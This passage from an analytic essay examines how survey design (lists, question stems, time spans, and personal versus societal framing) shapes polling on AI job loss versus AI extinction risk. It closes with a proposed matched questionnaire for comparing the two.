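- America Is All In (2026), a coalition that campaigns for action on climate change, asked for the top three concerns. Higher utility costs were in the top three for 38%, and strain on the local water supply for 27%.
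- The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* describes a November 2025 survey of 1,000 Americans, in which quality of life mattered more than electricity prices.

The first two polls produced almost the same figure for electricity costs, although people could pick only one concern in the first and three in the second. If opinion had been the same in both, the second poll's figure should have been much higher. The Issues & Insights poll opened by asking voters how concerned they were about their household's electricity bill, which may have raised its figure. The length of the lists could also explain part of the discrepancy.

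The Salata Institute instead asked people what they expected a large facility in their area to do to prices, pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life, and whether they would support building one. It inferred the importance of each concern from how it related to support, so nobody had to say which mattered most. This helps if people don't know their own reasons. But "quality of life" can include noise, traffic, pollution and even jobs, which gave it an advantage in predicting support over an item as specific as electricity prices.

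The opposite happens when a list splits one concern into several. IntroPsych's *Other Problems with Polls* describes an old advertisement reporting that more doctors recommended Bayer, a brand of aspirin. The doctors had chosen between Bayer, Nuprin, Tylenol and Tylenol II, so those who preferred Tylenol could split their votes between two versions. A list with one item for job loss and separate items for rogue AI, engineered plagues and AI-controlled weapons would similarly divide the votes of people worried about catastrophe, at least if they could pick only one item.

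### What people want the government to do

The ranking in an Australian survey seems to be the reverse of the usual American one. The research group Ready Research and the University of Queensland surveyed 1,141 adults in January and February 2024. Respondents' first priority for government action was preventing "dangerous and catastrophic outcomes from AI", according to *80% of Australians think AI risk is a global priority* (Noetel, Saeri and Graham, 2024). The campaign group PauseAI reports that 64% wanted the government to focus on catastrophic outcomes, 25% on job loss and 5% on bias.

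Each respondent chose three priorities, so the 64% is the share who put catastrophic outcomes among their top three. The option was also so broad that someone worried about cyber attacks, autonomous weapons or a power grid failure could reasonably have chosen it without considering extinction.

Extinction was a separate option on the same list, and at least a quarter of respondents chose it, about the same share as chose job loss. That comparison is much more relevant here than 64% against 25%, and it doesn't support the claim that Australians consider extinction several times as important as jobs. It's still a strong result for extinction, which came last or nearly last in the American surveys. The other options on the list may have raised or lowered the share choosing extinction. Some people probably felt that preventing catastrophic outcomes already covered it and used their other votes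 elsewhere, while others may have chosen both.

The same respondents also rated how concerned they were about various outcomes, and AI-related unemployment was among their top worries. So even within one sample, what people feared most differed somewhat from what they most wanted the government to do. These answers are consistent, because people may want the government to prioritise threats they can't deal with themselves. A worker may hope to deal with a threat to her job by retraining, but she can't inspect an AI system before its release.

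People may also doubt that a policy would work. If they think AI will replace jobs whatever the government does, they have little reason to use one of three votes on "reducing job losses". And some may think the government already deals with unemployment but neglects catastrophe.

Anthropic found a similar difference in the United States. Job loss was the most common fear, but people most wanted government action on AI to address privacy (56%), child safety (52%) and liability for harm (49%). Questions about what people fear and what government should do therefore produced different rankings in both countries, in surveys with different sponsors. The Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, part of a movement that takes extinction from AI seriously, paid for the Australian survey.

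A newer Australian poll fits this explanation better than the idea that Australians are less worried about jobs. In January 2026, the Minderoo Foundation surveyed 2,010 adults about their own concerns, and job losses ranked near the top, along with privacy breaches and criminal misuse. Two years of news about AI and work could have contributed to that ranking, but job loss was already among the top worries in 2024.

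### How much a list can change the answers

These comparisons all involve different polls, so other differences between the polls could explain some of the results. A split-ballot experiment avoids that problem. In 1987, Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott had interviewers ask one random group of Americans the usual open-ended question about the country's most important problem. A second group heard a list of four problems that people rarely mentioned in answer to the open-ended question, but could name a different one.

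| Problem | Open-ended question | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of public schools | 1% | 32% |
| Pollution | 1% | 14% |
| Legalised abortion | 0% | 8% |
| Energy shortage | 0% | 6% |
| All four | 2% | 60% |

Respondents in the second group could name a problem that wasn't on the list, and about 39% did. Most still chose one of the four listed problems, which almost nobody had named without prompting. A pollster who listed extinction with three other threats that people rarely name unprompted could expect a large share to choose it, and could truthfully report that respondents had been free to name job loss instead.

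Schools and pollution each got about 1% in the open-ended version, but more than twice as many people chose schools as pollution from the list. Each group had fewer than 200 people, so 1% was about two people. Answers to Gallup's most important problem question, where unemployment and technology each get around 1%, therefore can't show how job loss and extinction from AI would compare on a list. People might worry far more about one than the other when shown both.

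Schuman and Scott also asked about the most important national or world events or changes of the previous 50 years. Only about 1% named the invention of the computer when answering in their own words, but about 30% chose it from a list. Many people had probably taken "events" to mean wars and assassinations, and learned from the list that an invention counted. Open-ended questions could miss concern about extinction for a similar reason. A respondent asked about worries or problems may assume the question covers only things that have already begun, and leave out a possible catastrophe that she takes seriously.

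Open-ended questions therefore also restrict the answers, as Schuman and Scott pointed out, though less visibly. They are still useful. John Geer tested them experimentally in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?* (1991) and found that, on balance, the answers reflected people's important concerns.

Giving respondents a list of answers doesn't always change the ranking. In the 2008 voting experiment that Pew Research Center (2025) describes in its guide to writing questions, the economy came first with and without the list. The list mainly reduced the share of answers that weren't on it, to 8%. Among people who named one of the five listed issues, more than 60% chose the economy in either version. The financial crisis was in the news every day in 2008, so voters hardly needed reminding of it. Lists seem to change rankings most when they include items that most people seldom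 think about, such as extinction.

### Asking about the future instead of today

The stem can change the ranking even without a list. Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, tested this in September 2009 with 906 adults, in a panel that interviewers had recruited at randomly selected homes. Each person answered one of four open-ended questions, chosen at random. The first was the traditional one about the most important problem facing the country today. The second changed "the country" to "the world", and the third also changed "today" to "the future". The last asked for the most serious problem the world will face "if nothing is done to stop it". These are the shares who named each problem first:

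| Question about | Economy or unemployment | Environment or global warming | Terrorism | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The country today | 49% | 1% | 2% | 0% |
| The world today | 32% | 7% | 6% | 1% |
| The world in the future | 21% | 14% | 6% | 3% |
| The world in the future, if nothing is done | 10% | 25% | 10% | 2% |

The environment rose from almost nothing to first place without anyone suggesting it, and each step raised its share by more than chance would explain. Yeager and colleagues found nearly the same shift between the first and last versions in a telephone survey of 1,005 adults that November. The economy fell from 54% to 16%, and the environment rose from 2% to 21%. In a third survey, they changed only "important" to "serious" to check whether that word was responsible. The economy fell from 51% to 46%, and the environment stayed at 1%.

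The condition "if nothing is done" matters because people who think a danger is serious may also expect someone to prevent it, and would then have no reason to name it as a problem the world *will* face. All three conditions that made people more likely to name the environment also apply to extinction from AI: it would affect the whole world, it lies in the future, and many people presumably hope that governments or companies will stop it. Few wordings would be less likely than Gallup's to get people to name a threat of this kind.

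But rewording the question doesn't lead people to name every distant threat. Nuclear weapons could also destroy much of the world if nothing is done, yet no more than 3% of respondents named them in any version, and about 1% named disease. The extinction statement compares AI with these same dangers. By 2009, people had been hearing about global warming for years, so the reworded question could prompt them to mention it, but rewording can't do this for a threat that hardly anyone thinks about.

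AI may now be somewhere in between. Rethink Priorities estimated that 9% would name AI in 2024, but its question asked only about extinction and allowed three answers. A broader question that allowed only one answer would probably have produced a lower figure. The share could be higher after the warnings of September 2026.

The reworded stem wouldn't necessarily make people less likely to choose job loss either. Fewer people chose the economy when the experiments asked about the future because the country was in a deep recession and they expected other problems to matter more later. By contrast, most adults expect AI to reduce jobs over the next 20 years, while few name unemployment as a problem today. A question about the future might therefore lead more people to choose each of the AI threats, and the environment's rise in 2009 doesn't indicate which would gain more.

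Yeager and colleagues recommended asking both the traditional question and the new one. In the telephone survey, they also asked how much effort the federal government should put into serious future problems, and 76% said a lot or a great deal. Among people who had first heard the new question, 24% of those who wanted this much effort named the environment, compared with 11% of those who wanted less. Unlike the three-vote question in Australia, the effort question didn't make people choose, so they could ask for a great deal of effort on future problems without taking any away from today's.

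## Measuring whether a threat feels personal

Far more Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs than expect to lose their own. McClain and Park, and separately Gallup, found that more than seven in ten expect fewer US jobs over the next decade or two. When Gallup asked 23,717 employees about their current jobs in February 2026, 18% thought it at least somewhat likely that new technology, automation, robots or AI would eliminate theirs within five years (O'Brien and Sanders, *‘I don’t need help’*, 2026).

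Other results fall in between. Konduparty (2026) describes a June Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 53% worried that AI could put them or someone else in their household out of work. In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked about both the labour market and people's own jobs. So did Fox News, whose results O'Brien and Sanders summarise.

| Poll (2026) | What people said | Who answered | Share |
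|---|---|---|---|
| Bentley-Gallup | They expect AI to reduce US jobs over 10 years | Adults | 79% |
| Pew, June | They expect fewer US jobs over 20 years | Adults | 71% |
| Quinnipiac, March | They expect fewer job opportunities for people | Adults | 70% |
| Fox News, March | They expect AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates over 5 years | Registered voters | About 60% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, June | They worry that AI could cost them or a household member a job | Adults | 53% |
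| Quinnipiac, March | They are concerned that AI may make their job obsolete | Employed adults | 30% |
| Fox News, March | They are concerned that AI could eliminate their current job | Employed voters | About 30% |
| Gallup, February | They think technology is likely to eliminate their current job within 5 years | Employees | 18% |

The top and bottom rows are 61 points apart, but they differ in time span as well as in whose job is at stake, and some rows between them measure worry instead of expectation. To see how much it matters whether a question is about society or oneself, we need pairs of questions that are otherwise alike.

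### Time span, worry and expectation

Asking about a longer period doesn't seem to raise the share of people who expect the country to lose jobs. Bentley-Gallup's ten-year figure is higher than Pew's twenty-year one. Fox's five-year figure is the lowest, but about a third of voters told Fox it was too soon to say, and those who took a side split about six to one.

The time span should matter much more for a person's own job. Suppose a worker thinks that each year brings the same chance *h* of AI eliminating her job, if it hasn't already. The chance that it does so within *n* years is

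$$1-(1-h)^n$$

If *h* is 5%, her chance of losing her job is 23% over five years and 64% over twenty. She could truthfully tell Gallup that she was unlikely to lose it within five years, and tell another pollster that she was likely to lose it within twenty.

Trippenbach and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew survey of more than 5,200 workers in which 32% expected AI to lead to fewer job opportunities for themselves in the long run. That is about twice the 15% who told Gallup in 2025 that technology was likely to eliminate their job within five years, probably partly because having fewer opportunities is milder than losing a job. But it is half the 64% of adults who told Pew in 2024 that they expected fewer jobs in the country, even though both Pew questions asked about a long period.

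Neither of Quinnipiac's two questions mentions a time span, so time span can't directly explain the 40-point gap between them. However, the first asks what people expect and the second asks how concerned they are, and expectation and concern don't always match. YouGov's spring survey asked about concern in both questions, and the gap was also 40 points (76% for human jobs in general and 36% for workers' own jobs). For expectations over five years, the closest comparison is Fox's 60% against Gallup's 18%.

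These matched pairs leave gaps of 32 to about 42 points, so more than half of the original 61-point gap seems to come from asking people about themselves. The difference between adults in general and people with jobs explains little of that gap. In the Quinnipiac University Poll from March, 71% of white-collar workers and 73% of blue-collar workers expected fewer job opportunities.

Concern about one's own job has recently grown. The share expressing it in Quinnipiac's polls was 24% in May 2023, 21% in April 2025 and 30% in March 2026. Between the last two polls, the share expecting fewer opportunities for people rose from 56% to 70%. The gap between the two shares widened from 35 to 40 points, but personal concern grew faster in proportion, so the ratio between them fell from 2.7 to 2.3.

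### Why both answers can be right

Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, called the combination of pessimism about the labour market and confidence about one's own job a "Workforce Paradox" in the Quinnipiac University Poll release of April 2025. But both views could be right. If AI reduced the number of jobs by a tenth, nine workers in ten could still be right to feel safe.

Imagine ten workers who all expect AI to eliminate two of their ten jobs. Two of them do work that AI already does well, and each puts the chance of losing her job at 60%. The other eight put theirs at 10%. Adding up the chances gives

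$$2 \times 0.6 + 8 \times 0.1 = 2$$

which is exactly the number of jobs they expect to disappear. A poll would find that all ten expected fewer jobs and only two thought they were likely to lose their own, although nobody was fooling themselves.

If the other eight had each said 1%, the chances would have added up to about 1.3, and the group would have been too optimistic about themselves or too pessimistic about the total. People do tend to be optimistic about themselves. Neil Weinstein found in 1980 that college students on average rated their chances of various misfortunes as lower than their classmates' chances, which can't be true of the average student. To find out whether workers make the same mistake about AI, a pollster would have to ask them both what share of jobs AI will eliminate and how likely their own is to be among them. Comparing the share who expect *any* fall in jobs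 with the share who think their own loss is *likely* can't show whether workers are too optimistic about themselves.

The number of jobs can also fall without anyone being fired, if employers don't replace people who retire. The people who would have been hired lose out, and a question about respondents' current jobs will miss them.

### Whose job the question covers

Gallup's workforce survey covers people who work for organisations. It would leave out Jennifer Schalhoub, a freelance writer in New Jersey who recently lost work and believes AI may have contributed, according to a Reuters account cited by Konduparty. It also leaves out anyone who has lost a job to AI and not found another. Students may have the most at stake. In a five-country survey that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, 60% of students were concerned they would struggle to find work in a world with AI.

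Asking people about their current jobs may also miss what young workers worry about. In April 2025, 61% of Quinnipiac's youngest group expected AI to reduce job opportunities, but only 19% of those with jobs were concerned about their own. A 20-year-old who works in a café may not much mind if AI makes that job obsolete, and worry instead about the career she hasn't started.

The Reuters/Ipsos question avoids some of these gaps by asking about the household. It counts a retired man's worry about his wife's job, and a student's worry about her father's. It should also produce a higher figure, because a household can have more than one job to worry about. If 30% of workers were worried about any given job and the worries of two earners were independent, 51% of two-earner households would have at least one such job, close to the 53% that Reuters/Ipsos found. But many adults live alone or with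 nobody who works, and couples tend to share their worries, so the extra jobs probably don't explain all of the difference from Quinnipiac's 30%. Some of it may come from the word "could", which lets people count a remote possibility.

Reports of polls can confuse the respondent's job with other people's. The Center Square's *Poll* (2026) reports that about 70% of 2,585 registered voters were at least somewhat concerned that AI could replace "their jobs", but the title of its chart refers to AI "Replacing Workers". It is much more plausible that the question was about workers in general, which would put the result close to YouGov's 76%. If it was about the voter's own job, the result is more than twice Quinnipiac's 30%, even though the sample presumably included retired people with no job to lose.

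Axios' *Most lower-wage workers think AI threatens their jobs* (2026) reports that 52% of surveyed people earning under $50,000 a year were "fearful or unclear" about how AI could affect their jobs. That figure can't be compared with the others because it includes people who are unsure what AI will do to their jobs but may not be afraid of it.

Even figures from a single poll can conflict. In November 2025, Fox News reported that three in ten employed voters were extremely or very concerned about their jobs, but the highest figure it listed for the groups most likely to be concerned was 26%. Unless the two sets of figures come from different questions or different sets of respondents, at least one of them must be wrong.

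### Where the two judgements come from

People learn about the labour market mostly from the news, but they learn about their own job by doing it. In 1984, Tom Tyler and Fay Lomax Cook proposed that media reports change how serious people think a risk is for society, but have much less effect on how they judge their own risk. Researchers call this the impersonal impact hypothesis. For example, a bookkeeper who reads about layoffs at a software company learns something about jobs in the country, but she would learn more about her own risk from her employer's plans.

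The Gallup workforce survey partly fits this. At companies that had adopted AI, 23% of workers thought technology was likely to eliminate their job. Since about four in ten workers said their organisation had adopted it, the figure for everyone else must have been about 15%. Seeing AI used at work may have made the threat feel closer, though companies may have adopted it first where jobs were easiest to automate.

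Quinnipiac's trend is less clear. As the hypothesis would predict, personal concern didn't rise from 2023 to 2025, even though AI was constantly in the news. But that concern rose nine points in the following year. News may eventually affect personal judgements too, or more people may by then have seen AI do part of their work.

Personal answers may also reflect a general view of AI. In April 2025, 31% of employed Democrats but only 16% of employed Republicans were concerned about their own jobs, a difference of 15 points. The parties were 14 points apart on job opportunities for people in general, and Reuters/Ipsos found the same difference in worry about the household (61% and 47%). Democrats may be more likely to work in jobs that AI can do, but education doesn't explain much of the difference, since graduates were only six points more concerned about their own jobs than other workers.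 Some people who dislike AI probably say they are worried about their job partly because they are worried about AI in general.

People also commonly think about society when they make political choices. Donald Kinder and Roderick Kiewiet found in 1979 that Americans' votes in congressional elections followed their view of the national economy more closely than their own financial troubles. Gerald Kramer objected in 1983 that everyone surveyed at the same time lives in the same national economy, so differences in how they see it may mostly reflect party loyalty or error. His objection makes it harder to say what caused the votes, but people who answer a question about the economy are still often not describing their own finances.

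When someone names jobs as a concern about AI, they may well mean other people's jobs. In 2021, Pew quoted a woman in her seventies who asked what "those people" would do to survive. McClain and Park found that 63% of adults aged 65 and over expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, although most people of that age have retired. Their concern may not be purely altruistic, since a retired person may have grandchildren looking for work or may think that mass unemployment would affect her pension.

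Differences by age also give some evidence of a personal stake, since young people have the most working years ahead of them. McClain and Park found that the share of adults under 30 who expected fewer jobs rose by 12 points between 2024 and 2026, compared with three points among those aged 50 to 64. Gallup found a 13-point rise in one year among people aged 18 to 29, and the share of them expecting AI to increase jobs fell from 14% to 5%. But Gallup also found a nine-point rise among people aged 45 to 59, who were more pessimistic, at 84%, so having a whole career at stake can't be the only reason for the rise.

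### Applying the same test to extinction

The usual questions about extinction never mention "you", so people who say they are concerned about it may not be concerned for themselves, even though extinction would spare nobody. YouGov asks about the end of the human race, and the Quinnipiac University Poll asked in September 2026 about a threat to "human survival". CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm "people".

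People can know that human extinction would include them without feeling personally threatened by it. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% were concerned about human survival, and 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their own day-to-day lives. At least 20% of adults must therefore have been concerned about human survival without expecting AI to do them more harm than good. Some may have seen a small chance of disaster and a large chance of useful software. Others may have taken "day-to-day" to mean emails and shopping, in which case the question didn't measure whether extinction felt personal to them.

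Liberals are more concerned than conservatives about extinction, as they are about job loss. In September, YouGov found them 17 points more likely to be concerned about AI ending humanity. Unequal exposure could ex­plain a gap on jobs, since liberals and conservatives may work in different industries, but it can't explain this one, because an AI that killed everyone would kill both groups. The gap on extinction must largely reflect different beliefs about AI or different reactions to the same belief.

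Personal exposure to extinction risk varies with age. Suppose two people both put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 15%, the median in the Rethink Priorities poll, and spread it evenly over about 75 years, which is 0.2 percentage points a year. The one with 15 years left to live would face a 3% chance of dying that way, and the one with 60 years left would face a 12% chance, even though they agree about the risk to humanity. This may help explain the age gaps in YouGov's 2023 poll, which were about as large for asteroids as for AI.

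Questions about what the government should do don't measure whether respondents feel personally threatened by job loss or extinction. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that eight in ten Americans think the US government should prioritise protecting American workers and keeping AI under human control. A retired person could want workers protected, and someone who expects AI to stay harmless for the next century could still want it kept under human control.

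To compare how personally threatened people feel by job loss and by extinction, a pollster would have to ask the same personal question about each. For example, they could ask, "How worried are you that AI will cost you your job in the next 20 years?" and "How worried are you that you will die in the next 20 years because AI kills everyone?" The second question is unpleasant to read. Asking only about "your death" from AI would be easier, but the answers would also include worry about being killed by a self-driving car or a wrong diagnosis.

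Even if people rated job loss and extinction as equally personal, the scores wouldn't mean the same thing. Someone who loses a job can feel singled out when they compare themselves with neighbours whose lives haven't changed, whereas extinction would happen to everyone.

### Stronger signs of a felt threat

Respondents can say they are "very concerned" with almost no effort or sacrifice. If a threat feels personal, it should also show in how often people think about it, how it makes them feel, what they change in their lives and what they would give up to prevent it. Some AI polls have asked about these things, but mostly without distinguishing one threat from another.

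Rethink Priorities' question about worry in daily life came closest to measuring frequency. Asking people how many days in the past week they had thought about losing work to AI, or about AI killing everyone, would measure it more directly.

Trippenbach and colleagues cite Pew's finding that 36% of workers felt hopeful about how AI would be used in the workplace and 33% felt overwhelmed. Workers could feel overwhelmed by having to learn a new program every month without fearing that they will lose their jobs. The same paper reports that 57% of students felt daunted by the prospect of the future, but their worries could include rent and the climate as well as AI.

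Changed plans are better evidence, but only if the reason for the change is known. In the April 2025 Quinnipiac poll, 39% of employed people said they were learning new skills to use AI to be more productive at work. Only 21% were concerned about AI making their jobs obsolete, so at least 18% were learning without being concerned. Graduates were twice as likely as other workers to be learning (55% and 27%), perhaps because more of them had jobs in which AI was useful. Scott Segal, a social worker in Virginia, is a clearer example. He told O'Brien and Sanders that he believes AI could soon replace him and that, if it does, he plans to start a service that accompanies patients to appointments. A pollster could count people like Segal by asking whether they had changed their career plans *because of* AI.

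Behaviour is a weaker measure of whether people feel personally threatened by extinction than by job loss, because they can do little to protect their own households from extinction. Someone who carries on as normal may not feel threatened, or may feel helpless.

Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI extinction" remained very low from August 2021 to September 2025, with a small peak when the extinction statement came out. Searches for "AI suicide" rose much more after news reports about people, including teenagers, who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots. They warn that search data are volatile. People also search for what's in the news, and someone who has feared extinction for years may have no reason to look it up again.

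Willingness-to-pay questions ask people whether they would give something up. The Australian question about delaying advanced AI did this, but it couldn't show which threat people wanted to avoid. Questions about voting have the same problem. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) reports that 71% prefer candidates who support stricter AI guardrails, but a person could want guardrails to protect jobs, protect children or prevent human extinction.

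People can also prefer a candidate's position on AI without voting on it. Asked which party would do a better job on each of seven issues, 16% of respondents had no opinion about AI, compared with 4% to 6% for each of the others. If AI were deciding many votes, more people would probably know which party they trusted with it. A stronger test would be to ask voters whether a disagreement about AI and jobs, or about AI and extinction, would make them abandon a candidate they otherwise agreed with.

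### What the Seismic message test measured

Trippenbach and colleagues compared how likely messages about each threat were to make people act. They argue that campaigns should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. Two of the paper's four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that wants to mobilise the public on AI.

The first of the paper's two pieces of research was a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland). AI ranked low among important problems, below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Yet 57% were concerned about its effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. People who named unemployment may have had AI partly in mind, so AI's low rank as a problem in itself doesn't mean that people were unconcerned about its effects.

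Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), the press release for the survey, says people see AI as making their lives worse "in deeply personal ways". Concern about AI's effect on jobs and employment is weak evidence of that, because respondents could be worried about other people's jobs rather than their own.

Newer surveys suggest that AI has become a more prominent concern. GZERO Media (2026) describes a Public First poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, in which just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration. AI may also have ranked higher because the poll covered different countries and focused on the future. Futurion (2026), reporting on a Swedish survey with Seismic, found that Swedes were most pessimistic about AI's effects on disinformation and unemployment, and that a larger share expected AI to worsen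 unemployment than in the five countries surveyed in 2025. Respondents were judging how AI would change problems in society over five years, so their answers don't show how many feared for their own jobs.

The second piece of research was the message test, which 1,063 Americans took online on 20 and 21 October 2025. It used best-worst scaling, which the paper calls MaxDiff, to compare 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each respondent saw 15 screens of four random messages and picked the best and the worst on each. The paper describes the best message both as the one most likely to make people take action, such as signing a petition, and as the most compelling one. These criteria could produce different rankings, since people can find a message compelling without acting on it.

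Messages about jobs came first, and messages about children also did very well. Those about weapons of mass destruction had a modest score. People picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk more often as the worst than as the best, and existential risk came last overall. It was last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

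The ranking alone doesn't show how far behind existential risk was. Each message appeared about 3,500 times (1,063 respondents × 60 places ÷ 18 messages), so even a gap of 0.05 between two themes, on a scale from −1 to 1, would probably be statistically significant. A campaigner choosing a leaflet message might reasonably act on a gap that small, but it would be poor evidence that the public cares about one threat and not the other.

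Three messages are also very few to represent a theme. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, scored so badly that it pulled down the whole theme. The other two averaged about zero. A different set of existential risk messages might have scored better, and the paper acknowledges that it could test only a small number of the possible messages. The result for weapons of mass destruction suggests that messages about catastrophe can do reasonably well when they name a way it could happen.

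Seismic also had a stake in the outcome. It was already looking for groups to mobilise when it published its survey in July, three months before the test. That doesn't make the result wrong, and an organisation worried about catastrophic AI might have preferred extinction to come first. But Seismic chose the themes and messages, so it would be worth having someone with a different strategy repeat the test. Seismic acknowledges that the paper's psychological explanations, such as people's reluctance to think about death, come from research on other subjects. It has no direct experimental evidence that they apply to AI.

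Even a perfect version of the test wouldn't measure whether people feel personally threatened, because a threat to someone else can also be a very good reason to sign a petition. People aged 65 and over responded most strongly to the messages about jobs and children, though most have retired and their children have grown up. People without children ranked the messages about children second. Both groups were presumably thinking of other people.

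People can also fear a threat without acting on it politically. In Seismic's focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own jobs with political action, and often saw retraining as their responsibility. A frightened worker may take an accounting course and never contact a politician. Someone terrified of extinction may likewise pick the extinction message as the worst because she thinks a petition won't help or would be embarrassed to share it.

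Seismic sorted survey respondents into 20 groups by their answers to 15 questions. It selected five groups that were more willing to take civic action and that either were more concerned about some aspect of AI or felt their jobs were more exposed to it. One of the five, the "Tech-Positive Urbanites", were twice as likely as average to say that AI could soon do almost everything in their job. Another, the "World Guardians", felt their own jobs were less vulnerable but were almost twice as likely as average to worry that AI would make life harder for future generations. Both groups were good prospects for a campaign, but only the Tech-Positive Urbanites seemed to feel personally threatened at work.

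## Writing a fair comparison and checking a published one

None of the polls described so far measured all six quantities for both job loss and extinction, with matched wording, in one sample. A pollster could do it with eleven short questions:

| | Job loss | Extinction | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Open question | What, if anything, worries you about the growing use of AI in daily life? (Half the sample sees "in society" instead of "in daily life".) | The same question | A text box and a "nothing worries me" button |
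| 2. Likelihood | How likely is AI to cause mass job loss in the next 20 years? | How likely is AI to cause human extinction in the next 20 years? | Very likely, fairly likely, fairly unlikely, very unlikely, not sure |
| 3. Worry | How worried are you that AI will cause mass job loss in the next 20 years? | How worried are you that AI will cause human extinction in the next 20 years? | Very, fairly, not very or not at all worried, not sure |
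| 4. Personal stake | How likely is it that, in the next 20 years, you or someone in your household will be out of work because of AI? | How likely is it that, in the next 20 years, you or someone in your household will die because AI causes human extinction? | As in 2 |
| 5. Forced choice | Which should the government do more to prevent: mass job loss caused by AI... | ...or human extinction caused by AI? | Either one, or not sure. Then: is that much more or slightly more? |
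| 6. Agreement | Mitigating the risk of mass job loss from AI should be a global priority... | Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority... | Strongly or somewhat agree, somewhat or strongly disagree, not sure |

Both statements in the last row end with "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war", as in the original that Rethink Priorities used. Some people will disagree with the job loss statement because nuclear war is an odd comparison. But if the endings differed, nobody could tell whether the threat or the ending had changed the answers.

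### Why the questions come in this order

The open question comes first because, as Pew Research Center warns, closed questions on a topic make people much more likely to mention the same points in a later open-ended answer. For the same reason, the invitation should say only that the survey is about AI. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the professional body for US pollsters, suggests in its *Best Practices for Survey Research* that pollsters warn people about sensitive topics either at the start or just before the questions. Here the warning has to come just before question 2, because an earlier mention of extinction would prompt people to include it in their answers to question 1.

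Everyone gets the open question, so its base is the whole sample. People skip open-ended questions more often than closed ones, as Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates* explains. The "nothing worries me" button separates people with no worries from people who don't feel like typing, though a few people who don't feel like typing will press it too.

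The questions about likelihood and worry come next, before respondents have seen any argument for either threat. The phrase "mass job loss" deliberately sets a high bar. Pew's question about "fewer jobs" would count even a tiny fall, and comparing that with everyone dying would make job loss look far more likely than extinction almost by definition. But the stricter wording means the result won't be comparable with Pew's 71%.

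The questions about job loss and extinction have to cover the same time span, because the share expecting extinction more than doubled when Rethink Priorities asked about 50 years instead of 10. A span of 20 years, which Pew uses for jobs, may still favour job loss if people expect it sooner than extinction, so a pollster with money to spare could ask another group about the period up to 2100.

Using words for the likelihood scale is a compromise. Numbers are more precise, but the options offered influence the answer. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) reports that the median estimate of extinction by about 2100 was 1% in a Public First survey and 15% in another survey. Public First had people pick from six options, of which 1% was the third lowest (AI Impacts). On a scale that uses words, someone who thinks the chance is 1% can truthfully choose "very unlikely"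 but not "not at all likely".

"Not sure" should be equally easy to choose for both threats. In the web version of Pew Research Center's June 2026 questionnaire, it appeared slightly apart, below the other answers to the jobs question, and telephone interviewers read it aloud. If a pollster offered "not sure" this way for extinction but not for jobs, the extra "not sure" answers would make extinction look less worrying.

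Half the sample should see job loss first in every pair, and the other half should see extinction first. Comparing the halves shows how much the order changed the answers.

Since everyone rates both threats, the pollster can also publish how many people worried more about job loss, how many worried more about extinction, and how many gave the same answer to both.

### From the household to the extinction statement

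The household questions come after the general ones because people tend to avoid repeating themselves. In an example from Pew's guide, people who are asked how happy they are in their marriage and then how happy they are overall may leave their marriage out of the second answer. Likewise, someone asked first about her own family's jobs might answer the general question with only other people's jobs in mind.

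"Out of work" covers people who can't find a job as well as people who lose one. In August 2025, YouGov found that 22% of employed Americans were very or fairly worried about AI's impact on their current job, while 35% of all Americans who hadn't retired were worried about its impact on their future career. The groups differ, but a question about current jobs alone would clearly miss much of the worry about work. The pollster should ask at the end of the survey whether anyone in the household works or is looking for work, so that readers can see the results with and without households where no one does.

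For extinction, the household question also tests how personal the threat feels. Anyone who calls extinction likely in question 2 should also call it likely in question 4, unless they expect to have died of something else by then. A large drop between the two would be good evidence that people think about extinction without including themselves. This check doesn't work for job loss, which can be widespread without affecting a particular household.

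The forced choice comes after the ratings so that people don't adjust their ratings to agree with their choice. It names the government because people's fears and their priorities for government can differ, as they did in the Australian and Anthropic surveys. Both options need to be equally specific. When Pew asked in January 2002 what President Bush should focus on, 52% of people chose domestic policy and 34% chose foreign policy. When Pew replaced "foreign policy" with "the war on terrorism", 52% chose that and 33% chose domestic policy. A poll that set "changes in the economy" against "AI killing everyone" could produce a similar reversal.

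The agreement statements go last because they are one-sided and bring up other disasters. AAPOR's *Question Wording* gives an extreme example of how statements can change later answers. In a poll for the tobacco industry, 42% wanted to re-elect Dan Morales, the attorney general of Texas. After hearing several statements about his positions, some of them distorted, only 21% did. Two sentences about global priorities would presumably have a much smaller effect, but they can't affect the other questions if they come last.

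Moving the extinction statement to a new position in the questionnaire can affect the answers to it, so the result won't be comparable with the 2023 polls on that statement. AAPOR's rule is "If you want to measure change, don't change the measure," so a pollster who wants to track the trend since 2023 needs a separate group that sees the statement in its old position.

The parallel statement about jobs also deals with most of the acquiescence. If a share *a* of people agree with anything, and true agreement is *t*₁ for one statement and *t*₂ for the other, the observed gap is

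$$(1-a)(t_1-t_2)$$

If the same 17% of respondents agree automatically with both statements, a true gap of 10 points between the threats would appear as 8.3 points. This kind of acquiescence can shrink the gap but can't reverse it.

AAPOR recommends interviewing a few people about how they understood the questions before a survey goes to a full sample. Here it would be worth asking what they pictured as "mass job loss", whether they were thinking of their own country or the world, and whether they took "worried" to mean feeling anxious or thinking the matter was serious.

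### How many people the split-ballot test needs

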